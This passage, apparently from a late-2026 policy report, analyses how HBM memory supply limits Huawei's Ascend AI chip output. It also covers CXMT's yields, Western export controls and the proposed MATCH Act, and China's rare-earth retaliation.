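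CXMT raised 66.6 billion yuan ($10 billion) when it listed its shares in Shanghai in July. In its prospectus, it had planned to spend 29.5 billion yuan, none of it specifically on HBM. Wang and colleagues nevertheless expect a large increase in HBM production because they think the government will press CXMT to put AI chips ahead of profit. The figure of 100,000 wafers in 2028 therefore depends partly on a prediction about what the government will do. CXMT would also have to reach that figure after its equipment stockpile is due to run short.

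#### The move to HBM3E

In June 2026 Wang and colleagues thought CXMT was still struggling to make HBM3 reliably and might skip to HBM3E, a faster version that most of the world's AI chips then used. In August, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* called this risk production, which means running wafers before the process is fully proven, and gave 2027 as a possible date for mass production.

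Reuters reported in late October that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. Only 20–30% of its HBM3E met specifications. In tests, it performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than SK Hynix's HBM3E, and it was likely to cost more than foreign equivalents. The details come from two anonymous sources, but the yield is close to the 25% that Wang and colleagues had estimated for HBM3 four months earlier. CXMT had also sent customers a second version, changed to improve the yield.

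A company would not normally start production at such a low yield, especially when it could sell ordinary DRAM at record prices. CXMT is going ahead because Chinese chip designers cannot get enough memory elsewhere. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of 25 November.

#### How far CXMT can go without EUV

DRAM makers name their recent processes 1x, 1y, 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c, from oldest to newest. CXMT's main process in 2026 is roughly equivalent to 1z, and it announced mass production of a 1a-class process in September. Micron reached 1b without EUV by using multipatterning. Zakaria thinks CXMT could reach 1b the same way, which would give it memory dies good enough for HBM4, the generation after HBM3E.

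The base die may be a bigger obstacle. SK Hynix and Samsung make their HBM4 base dies on logic processes, which send data faster than memory processes can. CXMT could either use a memory process, as Micron did, and lose about 10% of the bandwidth, or use an older 12 nm logic process. Zakaria expects the next generation, HBM4E, to be difficult for China because it requires EUV in the memory dies and a more advanced base die. Samsung was already sending HBM4E samples to customers in July 2026.

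### XMC and Huawei's own-brand memory

The Wuhan foundry XMC, which belongs to YMTC, is a possible second source of HBM and plans to use its parent's experience with hybrid bonding. Tom's Hardware reported in January 2026 that XMC had bought equipment for about 3,000 wafers a month but was still developing its vias and would have to get its DRAM dies from another company. Five months earlier, Patel, Xie and Bennett had written that XMC was itself making HBM wafers for Huawei on a research scale and that another Chinese company, SJSemi, was packaging them.

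Epoch AI models XMC's output as a tenth of CXMT's, or about 3,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026. This would require XMC to use all the capacity it has reportedly bought. If XMC stacks CXMT's dies instead of making its own, some of that output may not add to supply.

Huawei uses its own brand names for the memory in its new chips, HiBL 1.0 in the Ascend 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 in the 950DT. It has not said who makes either, so the brand names alone are not evidence that the memory is Chinese. CXMT is the most likely main supplier, since it has the largest DRAM capacity in China and has sent HBM samples to Huawei. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT and Huawei to use a custom design that is faster than the industry standard. XMC and smuggled stacks could provide the rest of the memory.

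### Slower memory in the Ascend 950PR

Huawei has also designed a chip, the 950PR, that appears to need no HBM. Epoch AI thinks it uses something close to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM found in phones, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. A purported photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the logic dies for HBM. The 950PR also entered mass production in early 2026, when CXMT was making very little HBM.

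| Chip | Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | Mostly stockpiled HBM | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | Probably LPDDR-type | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM | 96 or 144 GB | 4 TB/s |

The two 950 models have the same logic dies, so they differ mainly in how fast they can read data from memory. Suppose a model's weights take up 80 GB and the chip reads all of them for each new token. For one user, the 950PR could then generate at most 20 tokens a second and the 950DT at most 50. Serving many users at once raises each chip's total output, because one read of the weights produces a token for every user, but it doesn't increase the speed for any single user.

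The 950PR loses much less when a model reads a user's prompt, a stage called prefill. The chip can process thousands of tokens together each time it reads the weights, so it spends most of its time on arithmetic. Huawei therefore sells the 950PR for prefill and keeps its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is better suited to writing the answer. An operator can use both chips but must then move data between them and buy them in the right proportion.

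H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed but not memory speed, so the two chips get the same score. Half of the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 are 950PRs, so its estimate of Huawei's computing power overstates how well the chips would perform in many uses. Patel and colleagues consider LPDDR unsuitable for serving leading models on a large scale and for modern reinforcement learning, in which a model has to write large amounts of text during training. Huawei's published plans do not extend the approach to later chips, though a continued HBM shortage could change them.

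### Why memory is the limit, and what could change that

China needs many more wafers for HBM than for logic. At CXMT's estimated yield, one memory wafer gives about 20 stacks of 16 GB, or a little over 310 GB, which is enough for three Ascend 950DTs with 96 GB each. One SMIC logic wafer supplies about 25 of these chips, so each logic wafer requires seven or eight memory wafers.

If CXMT starts 30,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2026, SMIC would need only about 4,000 logic wafers a month to match them. SMIC's advanced capacity is an estimated 60,000 wafers a month. Phone chips and other products use much of that capacity, and Huawei needs some for the 950PR, but SMIC could still make many more logic dies for chips with HBM than CXMT could supply with memory.

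SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI both conclude that memory is the tightest limit, but their conclusions are not fully independent, because Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimates of CXMT's HBM wafers. Other evidence supports the same conclusion. In trade talks in 2025, Chinese officials asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM, but not those on lithography machines or access to TSMC, according to Patel and colleagues. Reuters reported that Huawei and three other Chinese chip designers raised their prices by 20–50% in September 2026 as memory costs made it harder to increase production. The price rises are weaker evidence, since memory became more expensive everywhere.

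If CXMT improved its yield and made more HBM wafers, logic chips would gradually replace HBM as the limit on production. If it reached 100,000 HBM wafers a month at its present yield, SMIC would need about 13,000 logic wafers to match them. If CXMT also reached SK Hynix's 70% yield, SMIC would need about 37,000. That is nearly half of the 80,000 that Patel and colleagues expect SMIC to have in 2027, and other Chinese chip designers and phone makers would want some of those wafers too. A large supply of foreign HBM, smuggled or legal, would have the same effect much sooner.

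Huawei could also shift the limit by putting more logic beside each gigabyte of memory, which would use more of SMIC's wafers, or by finding software that needs less memory bandwidth. Packaging could become the limit if Chinese firms cannot assemble larger chips reliably. SMIC's logic output could fall if it lost servicing for its scanners.

Even with more memory, Huawei would still have weaker chips than Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and that this ratio will fall to 11 in 2028. It expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from 2.7 times to about nine times over the same period.

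## What export rules block and what they let through

The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix stopped selling HBM directly to China at the end of 2024 because of an American rule. The rule is one of many controls on chips, memory and chip-making machines that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan have introduced since 2019. These controls keep new EUV machines and the best new immersion scanners out of China. But a Chinese fab that makes older chips can still buy a scanner capable of 7 nm production, and ASML can still service the machines in China's most advanced fabs. In December 2026 the US Congress was preparing to vote on the MATCH Act, which is meant to close both gaps.

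### The legal tools

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the American export controls. Its control list describes goods by what they can do. The entries for scanners, for example, set limits on resolution and overlay. A company needs a licence to export a listed machine to China. Under a "policy of denial" BIS refuses every application, and under a "presumption of denial" it refuses unless the applicant makes a strong case.

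The Entity List names companies instead of goods. A supplier needs a licence to sell American products to a listed company, even products that anyone else in China could buy freely. BIS listed Huawei in 2019, SMIC in 2020 and SMEE in 2022. In December 2024 it added 140 more entities, including the toolmakers Naura, Piotech and SiCarrier.

A third set of rules applies to people. Since October 2022, American citizens, residents and companies have needed a licence to help a Chinese fab make advanced chips, even if the fab's machines are not American. The American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA withdrew their engineers from such fabs within days.

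The foreign direct product rule, which has the widest reach, lets the United States control goods made abroad with American technology or software, or with machines based on them. Under a related rule, foreign goods normally come under US control if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of their value, but BIS can lower that threshold to zero. Almost every advanced chip and chip-making machine depends on American technology, software or parts, so BIS could in principle control nearly all of them.

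When BIS applied the rule to chip-making equipment in December 2024, it exempted more than 30 countries, including close U.S. allies such as Japan and the Netherlands, and left them to write their own controls. South Korea received no exemption, so the HBM rule issued the same day applied to Samsung and SK Hynix.

The HBM rule covers memory with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre, which included every HBM stack in production at the time. It applies to stacks sold on their own. If a manufacturer has packaged the memory with a processor, BIS judges the package by the processor's performance. Smugglers have used this distinction to get HBM into China.

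### How the rules developed

| Date | Government | Main change for equipment and memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | Stops the first EUV sale to China |
| October 2022 | United States | Restricts equipment and American staff at fabs making advanced chips |
| July 2023 | Japan | Requires licences for 23 types of equipment |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Requires licences for the NXT:2000i and newer immersion scanners |
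| October 2023 | United States | Restricts the NXT:1970i and 1980i at advanced fabs |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Takes over licensing of the NXT:1970i and 1980i |
| December 2024 | United States | Restricts HBM and more types of equipment |
| April 2025 | Netherlands | Adds some measurement and inspection machines |
| September 2025 | United States | Extends the Entity List to majority-owned affiliates, then suspends the change in November |

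IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the Dutch government blocked the EUV sale at the last minute, under heavy American pressure. The 2022 rule defined advanced production as logic chips at 16 nm or below, DRAM at 18 nm or below, or flash memory with at least 128 layers. That definition covers SMIC's 7 nm lines but not its 28 nm lines.

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) updated its chip controls every year under President Biden but has made no substantive update since December 2024. The main new restriction of 2026 concerns chips rather than equipment. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued a rule in November on remote access to advanced chips.

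### The immersion scanners China can still buy

The rules sort immersion scanners mainly by overlay, the alignment error between layers printed on a wafer. The error is measured with the same scanner and wafer stage printing both layers, so it is smaller than the error a fab sees when it uses several machines. The most accurate group has an error of 1.5 nm or less, and a second group has an error between 1.5 and 2.4 nm.

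| Scanner | Who licenses it | Who in China can buy it new |
|---|---|---|
| EUV | Netherlands | Nobody |
| NXT:2000i, 2050i, 2100i and later | Netherlands, since September 2023 | In practice, no Chinese-owned fab since early 2024 |
| NXT:1970i and 1980i | Netherlands, since September 2024 | Fabs that make older chips, with a licence |
| Dry scanners | Usually no Dutch licence needed | Most fabs |

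ASML kept shipping the 2050i and 2100i under existing licences until the end of 2023, when the Dutch government partly revoked one of them. (Fudzilla dates the revocation to September 2024, which is when the next Dutch rule took effect.) Nikon, the only other company with significant sales of immersion scanners, needs Japanese licences to export its advanced models.

The weak point in the rules is the NXT:1980i, a scanner good enough to make 7 nm logic, including AI chips. China can import it as long as the buyer uses it for something else, so the licensing authority has to judge what a fab will do with a machine that may last for decades.

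### Allied rules came late, and China bought in the interval

Japan's controls took effect nine months after the American rules of October 2022, and the Dutch controls almost 11 months after. Because its export licences ran to the end of 2023, ASML had nearly 15 months to ship its best immersion scanners to China. Chinese fabs knew for most of that time that restrictions were coming.

ASML's results show how much they bought:

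| Year | China's share of ASML's machine sales | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14% | €2.2 billion |
| 2023 | 29% | €6.4 billion |
| 2024 | 41% | €8.9 billion |
| 2025 | 33% | €8.0 billion |
| 2026 | About 20% | €6–8 billion |

Stockpiling caused only part of the rise. ASML said it was also filling old Chinese orders that it could not meet earlier, when other customers were taking most of its output. Those customers delayed deliveries in 2023, which freed machines for China.

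China's share of ASML's sales has halved since 2024, but the value of its purchases has fallen by only 10–30% because ASML's total sales have grown quickly. The estimate is a range because China's one-fifth share of ASML's expected 2026 sales could refer to machines alone or to all sales, including service. China's machine purchases would be €6.3 billion in the first case and nearly €8 billion in the second. IO+ puts China's purchases of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026 at more than $13 billion, which is less than ASML's figures suggest, perhaps because it excludes the simplest models.

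China bought ahead and now has far more immersion scanners than SMIC needs for its current 7 nm output, so new sales restrictions come too late to limit that output soon. They would do more to limit large new fabs and memory makers like CXMT, which also needs immersion scanners to expand.

### Affiliates and relocated machines

Until September 2025, the Entity List covered only the companies it named. A listed group could set up a new subsidiary and buy through it until BIS added that subsidiary to the list. That month, BIS extended the list to automatically cover any company at least half owned by listed firms. It suspended this "affiliates rule" for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China.

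Restrictions based on ownership can also miss companies with access to advanced processes. Hua Hong is not a SMIC subsidiary, but it is licensing SMIC's 7 nm processes. The separate ban on supplying advanced production applies to any Chinese fab, listed or not, but to enforce it, officials have to know which fabs are making advanced chips.

A buyer can also change how it uses a machine. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*, supporters of the MATCH Act worry that Chinese chipmakers buy equipment for older plants and later move it to advanced ones. Installing and qualifying a scanner again at the new site would take months, but that is much quicker than waiting for a Chinese model. The owner could also leave the scanner where it is and convert the older line around it to 7 nm.

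### Parts

Restrictions on complete machines do little to stop Chinese toolmakers from building their own with foreign parts. American suppliers need licences to sell to toolmakers on the Entity List, but a Swiss valve maker or a Japanese optics company may not need one. This gap matters most for Aishengna, whose immersion scanner still depends on critical parts from Japan.

Governments find parts harder to control than scanners because ordinary factories use many of the same pumps, valves and lasers. ASML can track a few hundred scanners in China, but nobody can track every vacuum valve. A broad ban on parts would also hit makers of cars and medical equipment, while a narrow one would let buyers order through a company that regulators don't yet know. Parts with few other uses, such as the lens of an immersion scanner, are the easiest to control.

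### Servicing

American companies cannot service equipment at advanced Chinese fabs, but Dutch and Japanese companies can. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron still maintain lithography, deposition and etching machines there, including models they can no longer sell to those fabs. Both keep full-time staff on site. Service provides as much as 25% of some allied companies' income, according to ChinaTalk, while their American competitors have lost that work.

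If ASML had to stop servicing its machines in China, some of the experts ChinaTalk cites think the machines could become unusable within a year. ChinaTalk doubts that the fabs would halt. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers in China, and those engineers could join the fabs at higher pay. Only some specialised repairs need staff from the Netherlands.

Chinese fabs would run short of parts before they ran short of skills. The laser in a DUV scanner needs regular replacement and usually comes from Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton. A ban that stopped ASML's engineers but let Gigaphoton keep supplying lasers would do much less damage than one that stopped both. ChinaTalk suggests that Beijing RSLaser might supply replacements, but its laser is still generations behind, so it is unlikely to keep a 7 nm line running.

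A servicing ban is the strongest remaining measure against China's existing chip production, because it would affect machines that China already owns. Nobody has tested such a ban on a whole fleet of immersion scanners. The estimate of one year and the prediction that fabs would cope are both based on what people in the industry expect.

### What the MATCH Act would do

Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. It would give allied countries a deadline to adopt controls as strict as the American ones, and order the Commerce Department to impose US controls on their companies if they did not.

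U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) is the original House text. Representative Michael Baumgartner, its lead sponsor, offered a milder version for the committee's debate later that month, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). The two differ in several ways that matter to ASML and its Chinese customers:

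| | Original bill | April substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Licences for new equipment | Always refused | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at restricted fabs | Always refused | Licence required, with a less explicit standard |
| Immersion scanners | All, regardless of overlay | Covered through entries in the control list |
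| Companies covered by name or reference | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years |

Both texts would ban sales of the most important equipment to all of China, not just to advanced fabs. A 28 nm fab could then no longer buy the NXT:1980i, which would close the gap created by making a scanner's sale depend on how the buyer plans to use it. Both texts exempt existing fabs whose owners are based outside China, such as the memory plants of Samsung and SK Hynix.

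The equipment ban applies to machines that China does not make in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. PolicyRisk, which summarises bills, says the Senate version sets the threshold for high volume at 75% of demand in the restricted countries. Few kinds of machine would soon become exempt, because Chinese suppliers have just over 40% of their home market even in etching, their best major category.

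The original bill also names the machines that etch and fill the through-silicon vias in HBM. CXMT could still buy leading models from Japan in 2025, so this clause would make it harder for CXMT to expand HBM production once its stockpiled equipment runs out. The substitute relies on general categories instead of naming these machines.

Both versions treat every Chinese maker of chip equipment as a restricted facility. The substitute also directs officials to consider controls on particular parts, including lasers, optics, DUV light sources and the electrostatic chucks that hold wafers flat. If Japan adopted matching rules, Aishengna could lose the Japanese parts in its scanner.

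If allies refused, the Commerce Department could claim jurisdiction over foreign machines with any American content and restrict what allied companies do with American components. ASML is exposed to both methods because its light-source subsidiary, Cymer, is based in San Diego. The substitute also states that it does not require controls that would leave allied companies under looser rules than American ones.

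#### The risk of another rush

A deadline gives Chinese fabs time to buy more scanners. As many as 90 DUV scanners reached China in one recent year. At that rate, 37 more would arrive in 150 days, and 74 in the 300 days that the substitute allows with its extension. SMIC needs about 17 immersion scanners for all its 7 nm production, so even 150 days could be enough to import that many if most of the new machines were immersion models.

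The bill addresses this by requiring officials who want the extension to certify that it is worth the risk of further stockpiling, and to report what they have done to prevent it. The Dutch government could also refuse new licences before the deadline. ASML's capacity is another limit, since customers elsewhere want more scanners than it can build in 2027.

#### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act on 22 April, according to its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). Supporters then attached it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the plan for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

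IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considered the MATCH Act too broad and thought it might slip to the next year. Later that day, a senior House Republican released the text of a defence bill that included the Act, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). The House could vote within days, but the Senate must also approve the text and the president must sign it, so a delay into 2027 is still possible.

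The version in the defence bill is softer than the original. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that it would still ban the use of American technology in several critical machines that companies can now export to China. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, says this version also presses allies to stop servicing equipment at Chinese fabs. That is weaker than the original bill's order to refuse every servicing licence, and the difference could decide how much the law affects China's existing output.

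If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, a 150-day deadline would end on 30 May 2027 and a 300-day one on 27 October. Press reports in late November and early December still gave the deadline as 150 days.

### The case for the bill

The sponsors argue that China's advanced chips depend on allied machines and that the present rules let China get too many of them. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that without the machines China "can't make their own chips". This overstates what a ban on sales alone would do, because China already has the scanners. His claim is more plausible if the ban also covers servicing and parts.

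They also want equal treatment for American companies, which have been unable to service advanced Chinese fabs since 2022. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* presents uniform controls as serving the collective security of the United States and its allies. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, told the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that China will use ASML's machines to build an industry that eventually pushes ASML out of the market.

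A law would also be harder to trade away than a BIS rule, which any administration can change. Both House texts expire after five years, so the law would bind the next administration for most of its term before Congress had to vote again. ChinaTalk nonetheless describes the controls as nearly permanent if the bill passes.

### The Dutch and European objections

The Dutch government objects mainly to having its export policy decided for it. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it", according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), and made it a priority to remove the bill from the defence package. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise". Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said that allies must agree on controls rather than have them imposed.

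In an unusual step, Dutch members of parliament wrote directly to Congress. They warned that Washington could weaken the technological lead it wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Sjoerdsma planned to make the government's case in Washington on 9 and 10 December.

IO+ puts ASML's service revenue from China at $1–1.5 billion a year and its total Chinese sales at up to $9 billion. JP Morgan estimates that the proposed controls could reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*. That is half of China's present share of ASML's sales. ASML expects demand to exceed supply in 2028, so it could probably sell many of the scanners meant for China to other customers, but it would have more trouble replacing the service income.

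ASML has questioned the cost of the controls, and in 2024 its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, also questioned their motive, arguing that American restrictions were becoming more about economics than national security. The sponsors' emphasis on fairness to American companies gives this complaint some support, though ASML has its own economic interest in looser controls.

ChinaTalk compares the dispute to one in 1982, when President Reagan tried to stop European companies from helping build a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments ordered their companies to continue, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions within months. ChinaTalk argues that the Netherlands and Japan have less reason to resist now, because the sales matter to particular companies and not to national survival. They have also been negotiating controls with Washington for years, and have accepted that the United States may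 use its foreign product rule against smuggling through third countries.

Their objections could still weaken enforcement. BIS would need information from ASML and the Dutch customs service to know who was repairing which scanner in China. If the Dutch government felt coerced, it could meet its legal obligations without volunteering any information.

### China's counter-leverage

China has chokepoints of its own. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in strong magnets, lasers and many weapons. It also produces nearly all of the world's gallium, which some chips need. It has repeatedly restricted exports of these metals in response to chip controls.

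In July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its first scanner rules, China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences. In December 2024, a day after the American rules on HBM and equipment came out, it banned sales of both metals to the United States. The United States did not withdraw any controls in response to either step.

China's export controls on rare earths proved more effective. In April 2025, China responded to American tariffs by requiring licences to export seven of these metals, and within weeks some carmakers had to stop production because they lacked rare earth magnets. The United States then restricted exports of chip-design software to China, but lifted those restrictions in July after China agreed to approve more rare earth exports.

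The clearest effect on chip-making equipment came that autumn. On 29 September BIS issued its affiliates rule. On 9 October China announced much wider rare earth controls, claiming jurisdiction over foreign goods containing as little as 0.1% Chinese rare earths by value. Buyers making advanced chips would have needed case-by-case approval. China had in effect copied the American foreign product rule and applied it to the same industry. Three weeks later the two presidents agreed that each side would suspend its new rules for a year.

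The Netherlands had a similar experience in the same months. The Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen, and China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory. European carmakers began to run short of simple but essential chips, and the government suspended its order in November. Dutch ministers therefore have recent evidence of the harm Chinese retaliation can do, as well as their objections of principle.

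So far China's leverage has worked better against new controls than old ones. The bans on EUV machines, advanced immersion scanners and HBM all survived the truce, although Chinese officials had asked for relief on HBM. But BIS has added few new equipment controls since the truce. Fear of losing rare earths is probably one reason, and the Trump administration's interest in selling to China is another. The administration allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips there in return for a quarter of the proceeds, as IO+ notes.

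The MATCH Act would test this leverage again. White House officials have told the EU that the bill is Congress's initiative, according to 葉. In ChinaTalk's view, that could soften China's response, because the president could say he had no choice. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that referring such matters to Congress helps him in negotiations with China. But Chinese officials may not care which branch of government wrote the rule, and the president could still veto the bill.

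In April 2026 China's State Council issued regulations that allow countermeasures against foreign laws it considers to apply unlawfully outside their own countries. IO+ reports that a foreign company now risks severe penalties in China if it breaches a contract in order to obey another country's sanctions. If the MATCH Act passed, ASML might have to choose between breaking American law by servicing a scanner in Shanghai and breaking Chinese law by refusing.

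## How many AI chips China can make

Export controls have cut China's supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) more sharply than its supply of logic dies, and most AI chips need both. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Huawei would finish about 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, which together would have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's output. Other estimates of Huawei's annual production vary from 200,000 chips to a few million, mostly because they count different things.

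### Finding the scarcest part

For each chip with HBM, Huawei needs logic dies, memory stacks and room on a packaging line. The scarcest of these sets the number of packages it can start, and some of those fail:

finished packages = packaging yield × the smallest of (good logic dies / dies per package, good HBM stacks / stacks per package, packaging capacity)

Suppose Huawei put all its HBM for 2026 into Ascend 910Cs, which have two logic dies and eight stacks each. The inputs might be:

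- Logic: 15,000 wafers a month, a quarter of SMIC's estimated advanced capacity. At 14 good dies per wafer, that gives about 2.5 million dies a year.
- Memory: about 5.9 million stacks, the number that Epoch AI's figures imply. Of these, 4.3 million are left over from earlier years, 1.2 million come from Chinese makers and 0.4 million are smuggled during 2026.
- Packaging: 1.9 million packages a year. Huawei would have to start that many to finish 1.5 million Ascends at the 80% packaging yield Epoch AI assumes.

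| | 2026 supply | Twice the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Packages the logic dies allow | 1.26 million | 1.26 million |
| Packages the HBM allows | 0.74 million | 1.48 million |
| Packages the factories can start | 1.9 million | 1.9 million |
| Finished 910Cs, at 80% yield | 590,000 | 1.01 million |

Doubling the memory raises output by only about 70%, because the logic dies run out first and 1.7 million stacks go unused. This result depends on the assumed number of wafers. At 20,000 wafers a month, there would be enough logic dies for 1.68 million packages, and memory would still be the limit after doubling. The packaging figure is also uncertain, because half the Ascends in Epoch AI's count appear to have no HBM and may be easier to assemble. China's capacity for packages with HBM could therefore be well below 1.9 million.

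Patel and colleagues write that at most 20,000 SMIC wafers a month would produce "millions of Ascend die per month". They probably meant per year. Only about 80 whole 910C dies fit on a wafer, so 20,000 wafers would yield 1.6 million a month even with no defects. At 14 good dies per wafer, they would yield 280,000 a month, or 3.4 million a year. The article puts output at tens of millions a year if SMIC used all its advanced capacity for Ascends. The Decoder's summary of the article, *Huawei's AI chip production reportedly faces a critical shortage of high-bandwidth memory*, also gives the figure as millions a year.

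### Epoch AI's count for 2026

Epoch AI works from memory supply and matches each source of memory to the Ascend model that can use it. It then converts the chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak arithmetic speed with that of Nvidia's H100:

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Probably Chinese LPDDR-type memory | 750,000 | 380,000 |
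| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Nvidia's estimated 5.9 million chips have as much computing power as 23 million H100s. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, each with about a seventh of the computing power, so Nvidia's total computing power is about 26 times Huawei's. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges most favorable to Huawei, its total is only 6% of Nvidia's.

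Half of Epoch AI's total of 1.5 million units comes from a press report of how many 950PRs Huawei planned to ship, not from an estimate of how many it could make. Epoch AI notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends. But both figures depend partly on Huawei's own plans, so the match is weaker support than it seems.

Huawei's expected sales give a rough check on the figure of 1.5 million chips. Reuters' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year* (2026) gives expected revenue of about $12 billion for 2026, or $8,000 per chip if Huawei sells 1.5 million. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT. At that price, 320,000 950DTs would bring in $6.4 billion, leaving only about $4,700 for each of the other chips. Huawei may charge less than Epoch AI assumes or use some chips in its own data centres, and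 the revenue forecast covers only orders received by the end of April. The true number of chips could also be below 1.5 million.

Huawei's statements suggest that supply, not demand, limits its sales. In September 2026 its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said capacity was too tight to meet even Chinese demand, according to the Taiwanese news report *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市 專家潑冷水* (三立新聞網, 2026).

### The dies Huawei got from TSMC

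Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 is a poor measure of SMIC's production, because Huawei had a large stock of logic dies from TSMC. TSMC made the original Ascend 910 until September 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. American restrictions then forced Huawei to redesign the die for SMIC. Huawei later secretly ordered from TSMC again through Sophgo, a Chinese company. Epoch AI values the wafers from those orders at roughly $500 million.

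Patel and colleagues count more than 2.9 million dies, which would make the price about $170 each. CSIS had earlier counted just over 2 million, enough for 1 million 910Cs, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025). Some reports call the dies "chips", which makes them seem enough for twice as many 910Cs, since each 910C needs two dies.

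The larger stock could have supplied every Ascend that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 in 2024, mostly 910Bs with one die each, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs with two dies each. Those chips contain about 2 million dies. If a fifth of the packages failed, Huawei would have used 2.5 million dies, leaving about 400,000 in stock.

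Patel and colleagues nevertheless think SMIC made a large contribution. They expected it to produce enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, though many of those dies would have to wait for memory. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire raises the possibility that few or none of the 910B and 910C dies came from SMIC. The 950PR is a better test of whether SMIC can make AI dies in volume, because its smaller dies cannot come from the old TSMC stock. If Huawei ships 750,000 of these chips in 2026, that would show that SMIC can.

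### Why the estimates differ

American officials have used very different estimates of Huawei's capacity to make Ascend AI chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000", according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. He also warned that China was catching up quickly, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Six months later the White House approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. In a letter questioning the decision, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2025) wrote that it took account of estimates that capacity for the Ascend 910C would reach "a few million" in 2026.

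Nvidia told the government, in a report obtained by The Wire China, that Huawei would sell 1 million AI chips in 2025 and had the flexibility to "satisfy global AI chip demand". The report relied on outside estimates and did not adjust for the weaker performance of Huawei's chips. It also cited Huawei's stock of TSMC dies as a sign of the company's strength. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that Huawei would not have needed TSMC if China could make that many chips itself.

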